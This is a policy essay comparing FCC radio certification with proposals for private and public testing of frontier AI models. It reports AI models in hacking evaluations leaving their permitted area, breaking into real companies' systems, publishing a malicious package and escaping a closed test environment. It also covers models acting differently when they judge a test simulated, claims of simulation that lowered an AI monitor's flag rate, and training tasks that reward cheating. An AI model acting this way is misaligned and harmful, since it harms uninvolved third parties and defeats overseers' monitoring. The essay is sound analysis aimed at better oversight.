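Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine a developer as well as its models. An audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own safety policies, the law and industry best practice. Such an audit doesn't need an agreed limit like the one-watt limit for a Wi-Fi transmitter. But until law or industry practice becomes demanding, a company could get a good report by following a weak policy.

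The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit report deserves. Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and its conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as the starting point for all frontier developers. They want the leading developers to reach Level 2 soon, which requires more access to non-public information, less trust in the company's statements and a broader look at the company. At Level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet do an audit at Level 3 or 4, so the proposal calls for research and pilots to make them possible.

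The levels describe how thorough the audit was, so a higher level does not mean a safer model. A level 2 audit could conclude that a developer's safeguards are poor. The public could easily mistake the level for a safety rating, much as buyers may take an FCC identifier to mean that a camera is secure.

An accreditation programme would admit auditors at different tiers and endorse them for specialities, so an expert in cybersecurity would not automatically qualify to assess biological risks. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee them and could revoke their accreditation, and the government would give final approval to the non-profit's standards. The non-profit is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies.

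A good audit would not automatically benefit the developer legally. The proposal's "safe harbors" protect people who do safety research and auditing in good faith, provided auditors follow good practice. Governments could require audits from companies that want public contracts, especially in health and defence. Brundage and colleagues also want clearer rules on insurance for AI risks, which could lead insurers to ask for audits.

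Financial auditing is a popular comparison. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, for example, likens AI auditors to accounting firms. But an accountant gives an opinion on a company's statements, whereas a TCB decides whether a product may be sold. Brundage and colleagues cite consumer product testing laboratories, which are closer to the FCC's system, but they use the example to show that companies can safely share secrets with outsiders. Their comparison does not cover the certifier's power to refuse approval.

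### Notified bodies in the European Union

The European Union has long used private certifiers, called notified bodies, for products such as medical devices. National authorities designate and monitor them. TÜV Rheinland was acting as a notified body when it approved PIP's quality system. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends the arrangement to some AI systems that it classes as high-risk.

Under the EU AI Act, if a product already needs certification from a notified body, as many medical devices do, that body also checks the AI inside it. For systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, the supplier can avoid a notified body only by fully applying official European standards. For most other high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, the supplier assesses its own system. Where the Act requires a notified body, the supplier can't sell the system without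 that body's certificate. The notified body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system stops complying, and the national authority can withdraw the notified body's designation.

The EU put the European Commission, rather than notified bodies, in charge of general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. A notified body checks a system for a stated purpose, and a general-purpose model has thousands of possible uses. The EU also wanted to concentrate scarce expertise in one place. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also fine developers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model, but they do not need a certificate before release.

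Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the Commission intends to focus on whether signatories follow the code, and has told them to expect "increased trust". The code asks signatories to bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none. So the EU, which has decades of experience with private certifiers, chose not to let them decide whether frontier models comply.

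### Amodei's outline

Dario Amodei's proposal for American law is closer to approval before release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve AI without human involvement, and control of the industry's overall pace. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the tests would be compulsory and that the testers would be "government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license". The "and/or" leaves open whether private testers would have any role.

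The government could block a commercial release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It could also block training and internal use, which would partly address Apollo's complaint that tests of finished models come too late. But under the FCC's system, a Wi-Fi camera stays off the market until a TCB approves it, whereas a model would go on sale unless an official objected in time. To give the same protection, the law would have to make developers wait for a decision before release.

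Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) would require each large developer to engage at least one qualified evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models, and publish a review that includes whether it agreed with the developer's conclusions. The government might license evaluators. It could also rate them and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes were high.

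One of the framework's options for stopping a dangerous model would give private evaluators a lot of power. A government agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk by the developer or the evaluator. It could not act on its own view of the risk. If a lenient evaluator found the risk low, officials who disagreed would have to show that the evaluator lacked qualifications, independence, time or access. The FCC, by contrast, can overrule a private certifier (a TCB) simply because a device breaks the rules.

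Anthropic includes this option as a safeguard against arbitrary government action, and Amodei's November outline calls for a well-defined process before the government blocks a model. The concern is reasonable because a hostile official could use a vague safety power against a company for political reasons. But a written standard and a quick court appeal would limit that danger without making the private evaluator's opinion decisive.

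Amodei had also called for compulsory tests in June. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require tests for risks related to cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. An order would be quicker than a law, but a later president could cancel it.

Congress has not enacted any of these proposals. Democrats will control both houses from January, and Stanton reports that Senate Democrats plan to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation Congress passes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside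 Anthropic.

| | Who sets the standard | Who licenses the tester | What a pass does | Who can revoke approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Government sets outcomes; private regulators write the rules | Government | Keeps a company in good standing with the regulator it must have | The private regulator; government can remove the regulator |
| California's SB 813 | Each IVO proposes its own methods | A state agency | Counts as evidence in lawsuits | No approval to revoke; the agency can remove the IVO |
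| Brundage and colleagues | The company's own policies, the law and industry practice | An accreditation programme | Informs the public; may help to win contracts | No approval to revoke; the auditor of auditors can remove the auditor |
| EU notified bodies | EU law and European standards | National authorities | Permits sale, where the Act requires a certificate | The notified body |
| EU general-purpose models | EU law, with a voluntary code | No licensing | No certificate | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
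| Amodei's outline | Left to legislation | Government, if it uses private testers | Makes it less likely that government will block the model | Government |

### Private testers, public testers or the companies

Company self-assessment is quick, keeps secrets inside the company and uses the people who know the model best. Every proposed design includes some of it, but it may not be enough on its own. The FCC let manufacturers approve products themselves when the tests were well understood and the record of compliance was excellent. Frontier AI has neither well-understood tests nor such a record. A voluntary standard also can't stop a company from ignoring it, and Amodei argues that a single careless company can endanger the public even if most behave well.

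Delegating tests to private bodies is harder to justify for AI than it was for radio. TCBs granted nearly 34,000 approvals in 2023, far more than FCC staff could have reviewed. Even if five frontier developers each released four major models a year, there would be only 20 to test. OpenAI's policy blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed, proposes a stronger CAISI as the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models.

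The case for private AI testers is more about skill and flexibility. Brundage and colleagues don't want to rely entirely on governments having the expertise, capacity and agility for the job. Hadfield and Clark hope competition will draw money and talent into inventing better testing methods. A government agency may struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and a new administration could cut its budget or redirect its work. Private testers could also keep working if officials lost interest, provided the law still required the tests.

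Delegating tests to private companies reduces the number of staff a government needs, but it still needs experts to supervise the testers, because officials who can't tell a good evaluation from a bad one can't credibly withdraw a tester's licence. With so few developers, it would make sense to build the public testing team first, then license private testers to add capacity and provide a second opinion. Anthropic's framework allows for a different order, in which private evaluators start first and a government team later supplements or replaces them. That could bring in outside evaluators sooner, but the government would be least able to check their work when they were least experienced.

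### What could go wrong with private certifiers

AI companies could capture the system by shaping its rules. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies, along with AI safety experts. Few other people understand the technology as well, and competitors may expose each other's self-serving suggestions, but they share an interest in rules that are cheap to follow. Karpf (2026) has the same worry about Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, because Amodei proposed slowing the AI race when his company, Anthropic, was leading it and preparing to sell shares. Anthropic's interest is a reason to examine the proposals closely, though some, such as random assignment of evaluators, would reduce Anthropic's influence.

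*Both eyes open* raises the possibility that a company could also capture a tester by buying it. The FCC prevents this for radios by barring manufacturers from acting as TCBs. SB 813 only directs the agency to consider whether an IVO's operations and management are independent of the company it assesses. A flat ban on ownership would be easier to enforce.

If a certificate brings legal protection, a developer might buy the easiest one available and use it to defeat claims by people it harmed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. California's final law largely avoids this problem by letting courts decide how much weight to give an audit. Anthropic's framework is stricter, because compliance would create no immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability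 under state law.

But if a voluntary certificate brings little legal benefit, fewer companies will want one, and the most careless developers have the least reason to apply. Lawmakers who want all frontier developers tested would do better to require the tests than to offer more immunity. Until then, public contracts and insurance could encourage some companies to seek certification.

Certifiers might also compete by being lenient. SB 813 lets the assessed company pay its IVO at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That would stop the most blatant deals, but developers could still choose their IVO, and auditors in Gujarat wrote false reports because they wanted to be hired again. Anthropic's proposals for random assignment and pooled funding go further than SB 813. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026)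 suggests a central body to handle both accreditation and funding, which could keep companies from paying their evaluators directly. California could add random assignment to its scheme, but it would apply only to companies that volunteer.

Private certification would work only if there were enough good testers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know. Testing can also be expensive. According to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of tokens, which OpenAI paid for. A small non-profit could not afford many such investigations, and relying on the company under investigation to pay for them is awkward.

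A legal requirement would create demand and attract new testers, but they would need time to train, so Anthropic's six-month deadline looks short. The FCC had to give radio laboratories extra time to meet its accreditation rule, even though radio testing was already a mature trade. The Institute for Security and Technology says that OpenAI's blueprint lists obligations that must be met in sequence, without stating their prerequisites. The same applies to licensing, because if the law requires a licensed test before enough licensed testers exist, the government must either delay models or accept weak tests.

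Compulsory tests could also entrench the largest companies, which can more easily afford them. The usual remedy is a size threshold. Anthropic's proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether revenue thresholds spare them the cost. For example, large customers or insurers might still demand a certificate from a startup that the law does not cover.

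Thresholds based on money can also miss a dangerous model. A company with $100 million in revenue and a research budget of $900 million would be exempt from Anthropic's proposed rules, however capable its model. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may need less computing power in future, and suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities. A capability threshold would fit the risk better, but a small company's model would have to be tested to determine whether the law applied to it. A short, publicly funded screening test could do this without making every startup pay for a full audit.

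## Can an AI model be tested as a radio can?

Every proposal for private certification of AI needs a test that a private body can run and a regulator can check. Radio has many such tests. The FCC can leave the measurement of the Wi-Fi camera's power to a laboratory on another continent because the laboratory has so little to decide:

- The rules define the quantity, which is the power that reaches the antenna.
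- The limit is a number, one watt.
- A published method tells the engineer how to measure, so a second laboratory should get nearly the same reading.
- The laboratory knows roughly how far its reading could be wrong, because ISO/IEC 17025 requires it to work that out.
- The tested camera stands for the product, because the maker warrants that every unit will match it.

If one of these conditions fails, the laboratory has to use its judgement, which a paying client can try to influence. The regulator also loses its best check, since a second test with a different result no longer shows that the first was wrong. Radio testing sometimes fails to meet these conditions too. The FCC and the *Chicago Tribune* got different results for the iPhone 7, and pre-approval guidance exists partly for equipment that has no settled measurement method.

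### The quantity and the limit

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for AI models, defines what it measures about as clearly as any AI test. The model sees a grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted moves, and has to work out the rules and the goal. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch in March 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves taken by the people who finished it. A model scores 100 per cent if it completes every level in no more moves than the baseline.

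But a regulator needs to know whether a model could help someone shut down a hospital's computers, or would shut them down itself during some other task, rather than how well it plays puzzle games. ARC Prize warns that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

Tests of behaviour come closer to what a regulator cares about, but it is harder to say what they measure. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model", meaning roughly the one that best does what people intend. Part of its evidence was a test in which models faced difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the target it was allowed to attack in 48 per cent of cases, and Astra in none. That percentage is well defined, but it measures only how often a model crosses one kind of boundary,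 and alignment covers far more than that.

Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 82 per cent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent and Sonnet 5 in 12 per cent. No law sets a limit for results like these, so a testing laboratory could not say which of the models had passed.

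Radio engineers can calculate how far a one-watt signal will carry, so a limit on power also limits interference. A legislature could set a 5 per cent limit on an AI model's rate of bad behaviour in testing, but nobody knows how much harm that would allow. Anthropic thinks the rates it reports are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because its testing software actively tries to provoke bad behaviour. The company also doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use.

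### One model, two scores

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in one set-up and 70.3 per cent in another. The scores differed because of the harness, the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers from one step to the next.

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The other set-up, called a provider adapter, also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. Other models show similar gaps:

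| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The second figure for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that lists one score per model without naming the harness. The figure is probably an adapter score, because the table's figures for the other three models match their adapter scores.

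If a regulator set 90 per cent as the threshold for danger, all four models would exceed it with the adapter and none would with the standard harness. The ranking also changes, with Fable 5.2 scoring higher than GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness but lower with the adapter.

OpenAI and ARC Prize, the two organisations best placed to settle on a test method, argued about it in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every move, according to The Decoder. OpenAI blamed the set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize replied that a standard harness keeps comparisons between companies fair. Both were right, since a standard harness compares models on equal terms and a custom one shows what a model can do with the set-up its maker designed for it.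 Since September, ARC Prize has published both scores, clearly labelled.

The higher score matters more for a safety test, for the same reason that a laboratory tests the camera's transmitter at its highest power. But a camera has a limited number of settings, while anyone can write a new harness. Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported in July, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, that their harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33 to 95.35 per cent. They reran the games with weak results and kept the better score, which inflates the total but is unlikely to explain most of an 82-point gain. The best score a tester gets is therefore a minimum for what the model can do, and the tester can't report a maximum.

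A written standard could solve part of this by specifying the harness, the number of attempts and the amount of reasoning allowed. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on its reasoning setting, and it did worse on the "low" setting than with reasoning switched off.

A standard for testing AI models could not be as open as the one for radios. Anyone can read how a laboratory will measure a radio, and knowing the method doesn't change what the radio transmits unless the manufacturer cheats. But an AI model that has seen the test questions during training may remember the answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the competition's organisers therefore report top scores only on tasks they keep hidden. Outsiders can't repeat such a test from the published report, so a second laboratory would need access to the same hidden tasks.

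AI tests also become outdated quickly. The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51 per cent in March to 100 per cent in November. Once a model gets everything right, the test can no longer measure the limits of its abilities, and the regulator needs a harder one.

### A thousand trials without a failure

Suppose a laboratory gives a model 1,000 independent tasks that might tempt it to do something harmful, and it never does. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

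(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 per cent.

The laboratory can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, but a model with a higher rate would probably have failed at least once. Over a billion similar uses, a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean about three million failures, though the true number could also be zero.

If a model passes every trial, the upper bound on its failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. To show that a billion uses would produce no more than 1,000 failures, the laboratory would need about three million trials without a failure. That is feasible for simple questions, but the hacking exercises in which Claude models attacked real systems lasted between 10 and 34 hours each, according to Anthropic. Three million runs of ten hours each would occupy 10,000 machines for about four months.

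The formula helps interpret a reported zero. If OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's respect for boundaries 100 times, its result of 0 per cent rules out only failure rates above about 3 per cent. Anthropic also simulated the attack on Hugging Face, and none of its eight production models carried it out. A version of Claude that it had trained to cheat carried it out in 38 per cent of runs, with a margin of error from 26 to 52 per cent. About 50 runs would give a margin that wide. If each production model also had 50 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

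A small sample of tests can easily miss a rare failure. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude had broken into real systems in six of them, or about one in 23,500 (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had only a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six.

Four of the six failures came from the same exercise, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address. Such clustering undermines the assumption that the trials are independent. If a laboratory runs ten exercises 100 times each, and each exercise either always or never provokes the failure, the 1,000 runs amount to only ten independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 26 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

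### Do the tests resemble real use?

Even the figure of three million failures is valid only if the billion uses are like the 1,000 trials. More trials reduce the statistical error, but they don't help if the laboratory tests the wrong situation.

Anthropic's pre-release tests did not indicate that its models would behave as badly as they did in these incidents. It had never given a model a hacking exercise that could not be solved within the permitted area and that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. It has since added such a test but expects that other gaps remain. It says that building evaluations that represent how a model behaves in actual use is an open research problem.

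A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. When Anthropic re-created the incidents, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where their written reasoning described the environment as simulated. They were right, and they might have behaved better with real systems, in which case the test overstates the danger. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, the test would understate the danger, which is worse because the laboratory would pass the model. Testers can't yet say how large the error is, and often can't tell whether a test overstates or understates the danger.

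Some phones also behave differently when a sensor detects a body nearby, which complicated the *Tribune*'s measurements. Engineers know what the sensor responds to and can trigger it on purpose, but someone testing an AI model has to guess which signs of a test change the model's behavior.

A model's explanations are a poor substitute for measurement. In July Anthropic concluded, largely from the models' written reasoning, that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. By September it had decided that this reasoning did not justify such strong claims. When Anthropic edited the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

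Small changes to a test can affect the result more than the tester expects. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 continued to engage with a real company's system about 69 per cent of the time. Evidence that the company was real barely changed this rate, but a notice that access was not permitted cut it to about 23 per cent, and a direct instruction to stay out cut it to zero. Two laboratories testing the same model for the same fault could therefore get opposite results because one wrote a clearer instruction.

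Sampling works better for AI than for radio equipment because copies of a model are exact, while two cameras from one factory always differ slightly. But the product people use also includes safeguards, which testers often switch off to find out what the model can do without them. Filters that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. Brundage and colleagues warn against treating an assessment of one component as if it covered the whole system. A laboratory should test the model with and without safeguards, and state which result is which. A test without safeguards is still useful because someone may find a way around them or steal the model.

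### Keeping a test inside the laboratory

If an engineer measures the Wi-Fi camera badly, the usual result is a wrong number. A badly run AI test can itself harm outsiders.

The four incidents at Anthropic happened in hacking exercises that an outside testing company, Irregular, had built. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but the machines were online and neither company knew. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its target and got into a database. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third company's system and stopped once it recognised that the system was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to end the exercise, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and it went on to break into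 a third party's machine.

Anthropic reached two of the companies affected by the first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything. A test laboratory therefore can't rely on outside complaints to learn that something has gone wrong.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of outsiders who test its unreleased models on hacking with reduced safeguards:

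- Run the test in an isolated environment without internet access by default, and confirm this before every evaluation.
- Look for ways out of the environment beforehand, under close human supervision.
- Make sure the task can be solved, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere.
- Tell the model what it may and may not do, as an instruction. "You should not access the internet" still works if the machine turns out to be online, but "you do not have internet access" becomes false.
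- Monitor the model during the test, and end the exercise if it goes outside the permitted area.

An accreditor could check most of these on a visit, and visits are good at finding incompetence. The assessor could ask the staff to show that the network is closed and to stop a test halfway through. Radio laboratories must validate their test chambers every three years, but an AI laboratory would have to check its test environment far more often, because one wrong setting can open the network.

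Monitoring is the hardest of these to accredit. Anthropic ran the record of the Mythos 5 incident through one of its monitors, which is itself an AI model. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions when the record included Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated, and about half when Anthropic removed those claims. An assessor would need to confirm that the laboratory has a monitor and test it on known bad cases.

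Isolation can fail even when the test environment is configured correctly. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. A laboratory that tests hacking ability needs defences that can contain the most capable model it might receive, without knowing in advance how capable that model will be.

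Isolation also makes a test of an AI model less realistic. A radio chamber improves the measurement by keeping out other signals, but a model cut off from the internet works in conditions unlike much of its ordinary work, and may be more likely to recognise the test. Anthropic allows for tests that need internet access if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds the test's limits. Until they can, it seems better to accept a less realistic test, and state that limitation in the report, than to put outsiders at risk.

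### What a private tester can already check

Many of AI companies' promises can be checked without relying on unreliable tests of behaviour. In August, for example, Anthropic reported that it had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and had reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to systems that hold its models. An auditor can try to send traffic out and can count the accounts. Both checks give definite results, and a second auditor can repeat them.

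A private tester can also confirm that a developer ran a test it has described. To do so, the tester needs the exact version of the model, the harness, the date, the number of trials and every result, including the bad ones. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test or whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes, readers learned of the lower score of 62.7 per cent because ARC Prize published both numbers the same day, but few tests have an independent organiser that will do this.

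AI tests leave unusually complete records. After the July incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Software selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review more closely, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Copied results, like those from the radio laboratory in Dongguan, should also be easier to spot, because two long runs by the same model will almost never match word for word.

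The tester should collect these records directly, because a developer that selects the files can leave some out, even by accident. Anthropic's first search, which covered 141,006 runs, missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

An audit can confirm that a developer has a safety control without showing that the control is good enough. Anthropic uses software to flag faulty tasks in its training, since tasks that reward cheating can teach a model to misbehave. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed these flags as false alarms, and the faulty tasks stayed in use. An auditor who only confirmed that someone had reviewed every flag would have missed the problem.

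Simple checks are still very useful. Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been offline as intended. A yes-or-no check of the network connection would have helped more than a better theory of how models behave.

### Which tests should government staff keep?

An AI rule modelled on the FCC's pre-approval guidance could let private testers handle checks that have a fixed standard and require a government decision on everything else.

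Most radios are approved without pre-approval guidance. By the larger of the FCC's counts, guidance applications in 2025 came to roughly a tenth of the approvals that certifiers granted in 2023. A similar rule for AI would cover most of the risks that people worry about. Brundage and colleagues propose audits that cover four kinds of risk, and only information security can be checked mainly against a fixed standard. Assessing the other three (deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and social harms such as addiction) depends heavily on immature tests.

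The number of models would be manageable. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. If government staff spent eight weeks on each of 20 major models a year, three or four full-time teams could keep up. However, releases tend to come in bunches, and developers would not welcome an eight-week wait.

Government staff don't necessarily know how to measure these things any better. On 4 August, the British government's AI Security Institute reported an incident of its own. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the live internet for a hacking test, and the model took unauthorised actions there. Public testing laboratories would need the same checks as private ones.

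The better argument for involving government is that somebody has to decide what an ambiguous result means. If a model does something severely harmful in a third of hostile simulations, a company chosen and paid by the developer should not decide whether the public should tolerate that risk. A government team that saw results from every developer could also learn sooner which tests predict trouble in actual use.

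Private testers could run tests and send the results to government staff, who would approve the method beforehand and make the decision afterwards. The testers should also be free to go beyond an official list of tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of only confirming the ones a company has picked, partly because developers can learn to do well on a test they know is coming.

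The government could take a test off its list once two teams working separately get the same result within a stated margin of error and the test's results have matched what models later did in use. Tests of ability that use a fixed harness could meet the first requirement fairly soon. Tests of how a model behaves when its input gives no sign that anyone is checking will probably stay on the list longest.

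## When should an AI certificate apply, and what should end it?

A Wi-Fi camera does no harm while it is still in the factory, so the FCC loses little by waiting to require certification until the maker wants to sell it. A frontier AI model, however, can do harm before its release, because the developer may already be using it to write code and run research, and a thief could copy its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and use it too.

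### Before training, internal use or release

| When the check takes place | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Poor security around the weights, dangerous material in the training data, test environments that a model could escape | What the finished model can do |
| Before internal use | Dangerous abilities, a tendency to cheat or evade monitoring, too much access to the company's systems | How the public will misuse the model |
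| Before release | Public safeguards that fail, abilities too dangerous to offer to customers | Theft or damage that has already happened |

A check before training is an inspection of the developer, since there is no model to measure yet. It is the only one of the three checks that comes before the developer's own tests, which can go wrong. An inspector might have found the software flaw that let OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face, but could easily have missed it, as OpenAI did.

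*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) found that developers increasingly use their most capable models for AI research inside the company, with no standard procedure for reporting on these models. Internal use has no clear launch date because it grows gradually, from a few researchers trying an early version to the model editing the company's own software. The paper defines internally deployed models as those that carry out privileged tasks, so a workable trigger for the check could be the first time a model gets permission to change important code or act without a person's approval.

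The law often leaves it unclear whether internal use counts as deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that in most of the cases it examined, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, uses a narrower definition. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, and giving it to an outside tester doesn't count (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Under separate rules for internal use, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must explain how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", and send the state a summary of its assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. A model could therefore be used internally for months before the state hears about it.

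A check before release lets testers examine the product as customers will get it, including its filters and monitoring. The outcome of the check can fall between full approval and refusal. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, restricted access and hosted access as options for different levels of risk. It also warns that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) cannot rule out unknown risks. That is a good reason to start with a small group of customers even when every test has gone well.

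For the most capable models, the main check should come before internal use, because that is the earliest anyone can test the model itself. A shorter check of the public safeguards could follow before release. Developers would reasonably object to stopping work for eight weeks each time training produces a better version, so they could start using the new version immediately, as long as it had no access to the systems that monitor it or store its weights until the testers had finished.

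### Which updates need a new certificate?

The FCC sorts changes to a camera by their effect on the radio signal, but an AI model has no single output that a tester can measure separately from everything else the model does. A rule for AI could still use the FCC's three outcomes: file nothing, file test data, or apply again.

| What changes | No notice | Notice with test data | New certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
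| New weights, trained from scratch | Never | Never | Always |
| Further training of the same model | Never | Results stay within an agreed margin | A result moves outside the margin |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | Changes of tone or format | A reworded safety instruction | Removal of an instruction on which the certificate relied |
| Tools | A quicker version of a tool the testers used | A new tool that only looks things up | A tool that gives the model new powers, such as running programs unattended |
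| Computing at run time | Up to the most that the testers tried | More than that, with results within the margin | More than that, with a result outside it |

The table has a row for computing at run time because the reasoning setting alone can greatly change a model's score, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

Further training can matter even more. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is the earlier Kimi K3 with a lot of extra training, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Although the version number only changed from 3 to 3.1, the share of tasks solved on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws rose from 33.3 per cent to 81 per cent, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

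The purpose of an update also doesn't reveal its effect. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking skill rose steadily as Moonshot trained it more. Moonshot attributed the increase to security material in its general data and to security tasks among the many tasks it used in training. A developer could truthfully have described the update as an improvement in coding, so the table relies on test results for further training.

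The margin should apply to the total change from the version the testers certified. If each update only had to stay within two percentage points of the one before, ten updates could raise a dangerous score by 20 points without anyone applying for a new certificate.

Someone also has to decide which category a change belongs in. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model, but large developers describe in their own safety frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial. Camera makers similarly decide for themselves which changes need no filing. An AI developer could log every change, and the tester could rerun the tests on a random sample of the unreported ones.

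Brundage and colleagues ask when an audit's conclusions stop being valid. In their proposal, each certificate would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the way customers reach the model. If one of these changed materially, a "live certification" would be flagged or downgraded automatically until someone had reviewed the change. Things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, would get a thorough review once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would prompt an extra review, and software would monitor the model's behaviour continuously for changes.

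Their list of conditions fits the table well, since each condition changes the version, the configuration or the route to the customer. They don't say how large a change has to be, and they acknowledge that there is no consensus on what should trigger recertification. An agreed margin on a fixed set of tests would at least give developers and auditors a specific threshold to debate.

Automatic downgrading works for the certificate that Brundage and colleagues describe because that certificate mainly informs the public. If a developer needed the certificate to operate, an automatic lapse over a trivial edit could suddenly cut off millions of customers. The risk of a lapse could also make a developer hesitate to fix a newly discovered way around its safeguards, which it should do the same day. Developers should therefore release urgent safety fixes first and submit the test data within a few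 days.

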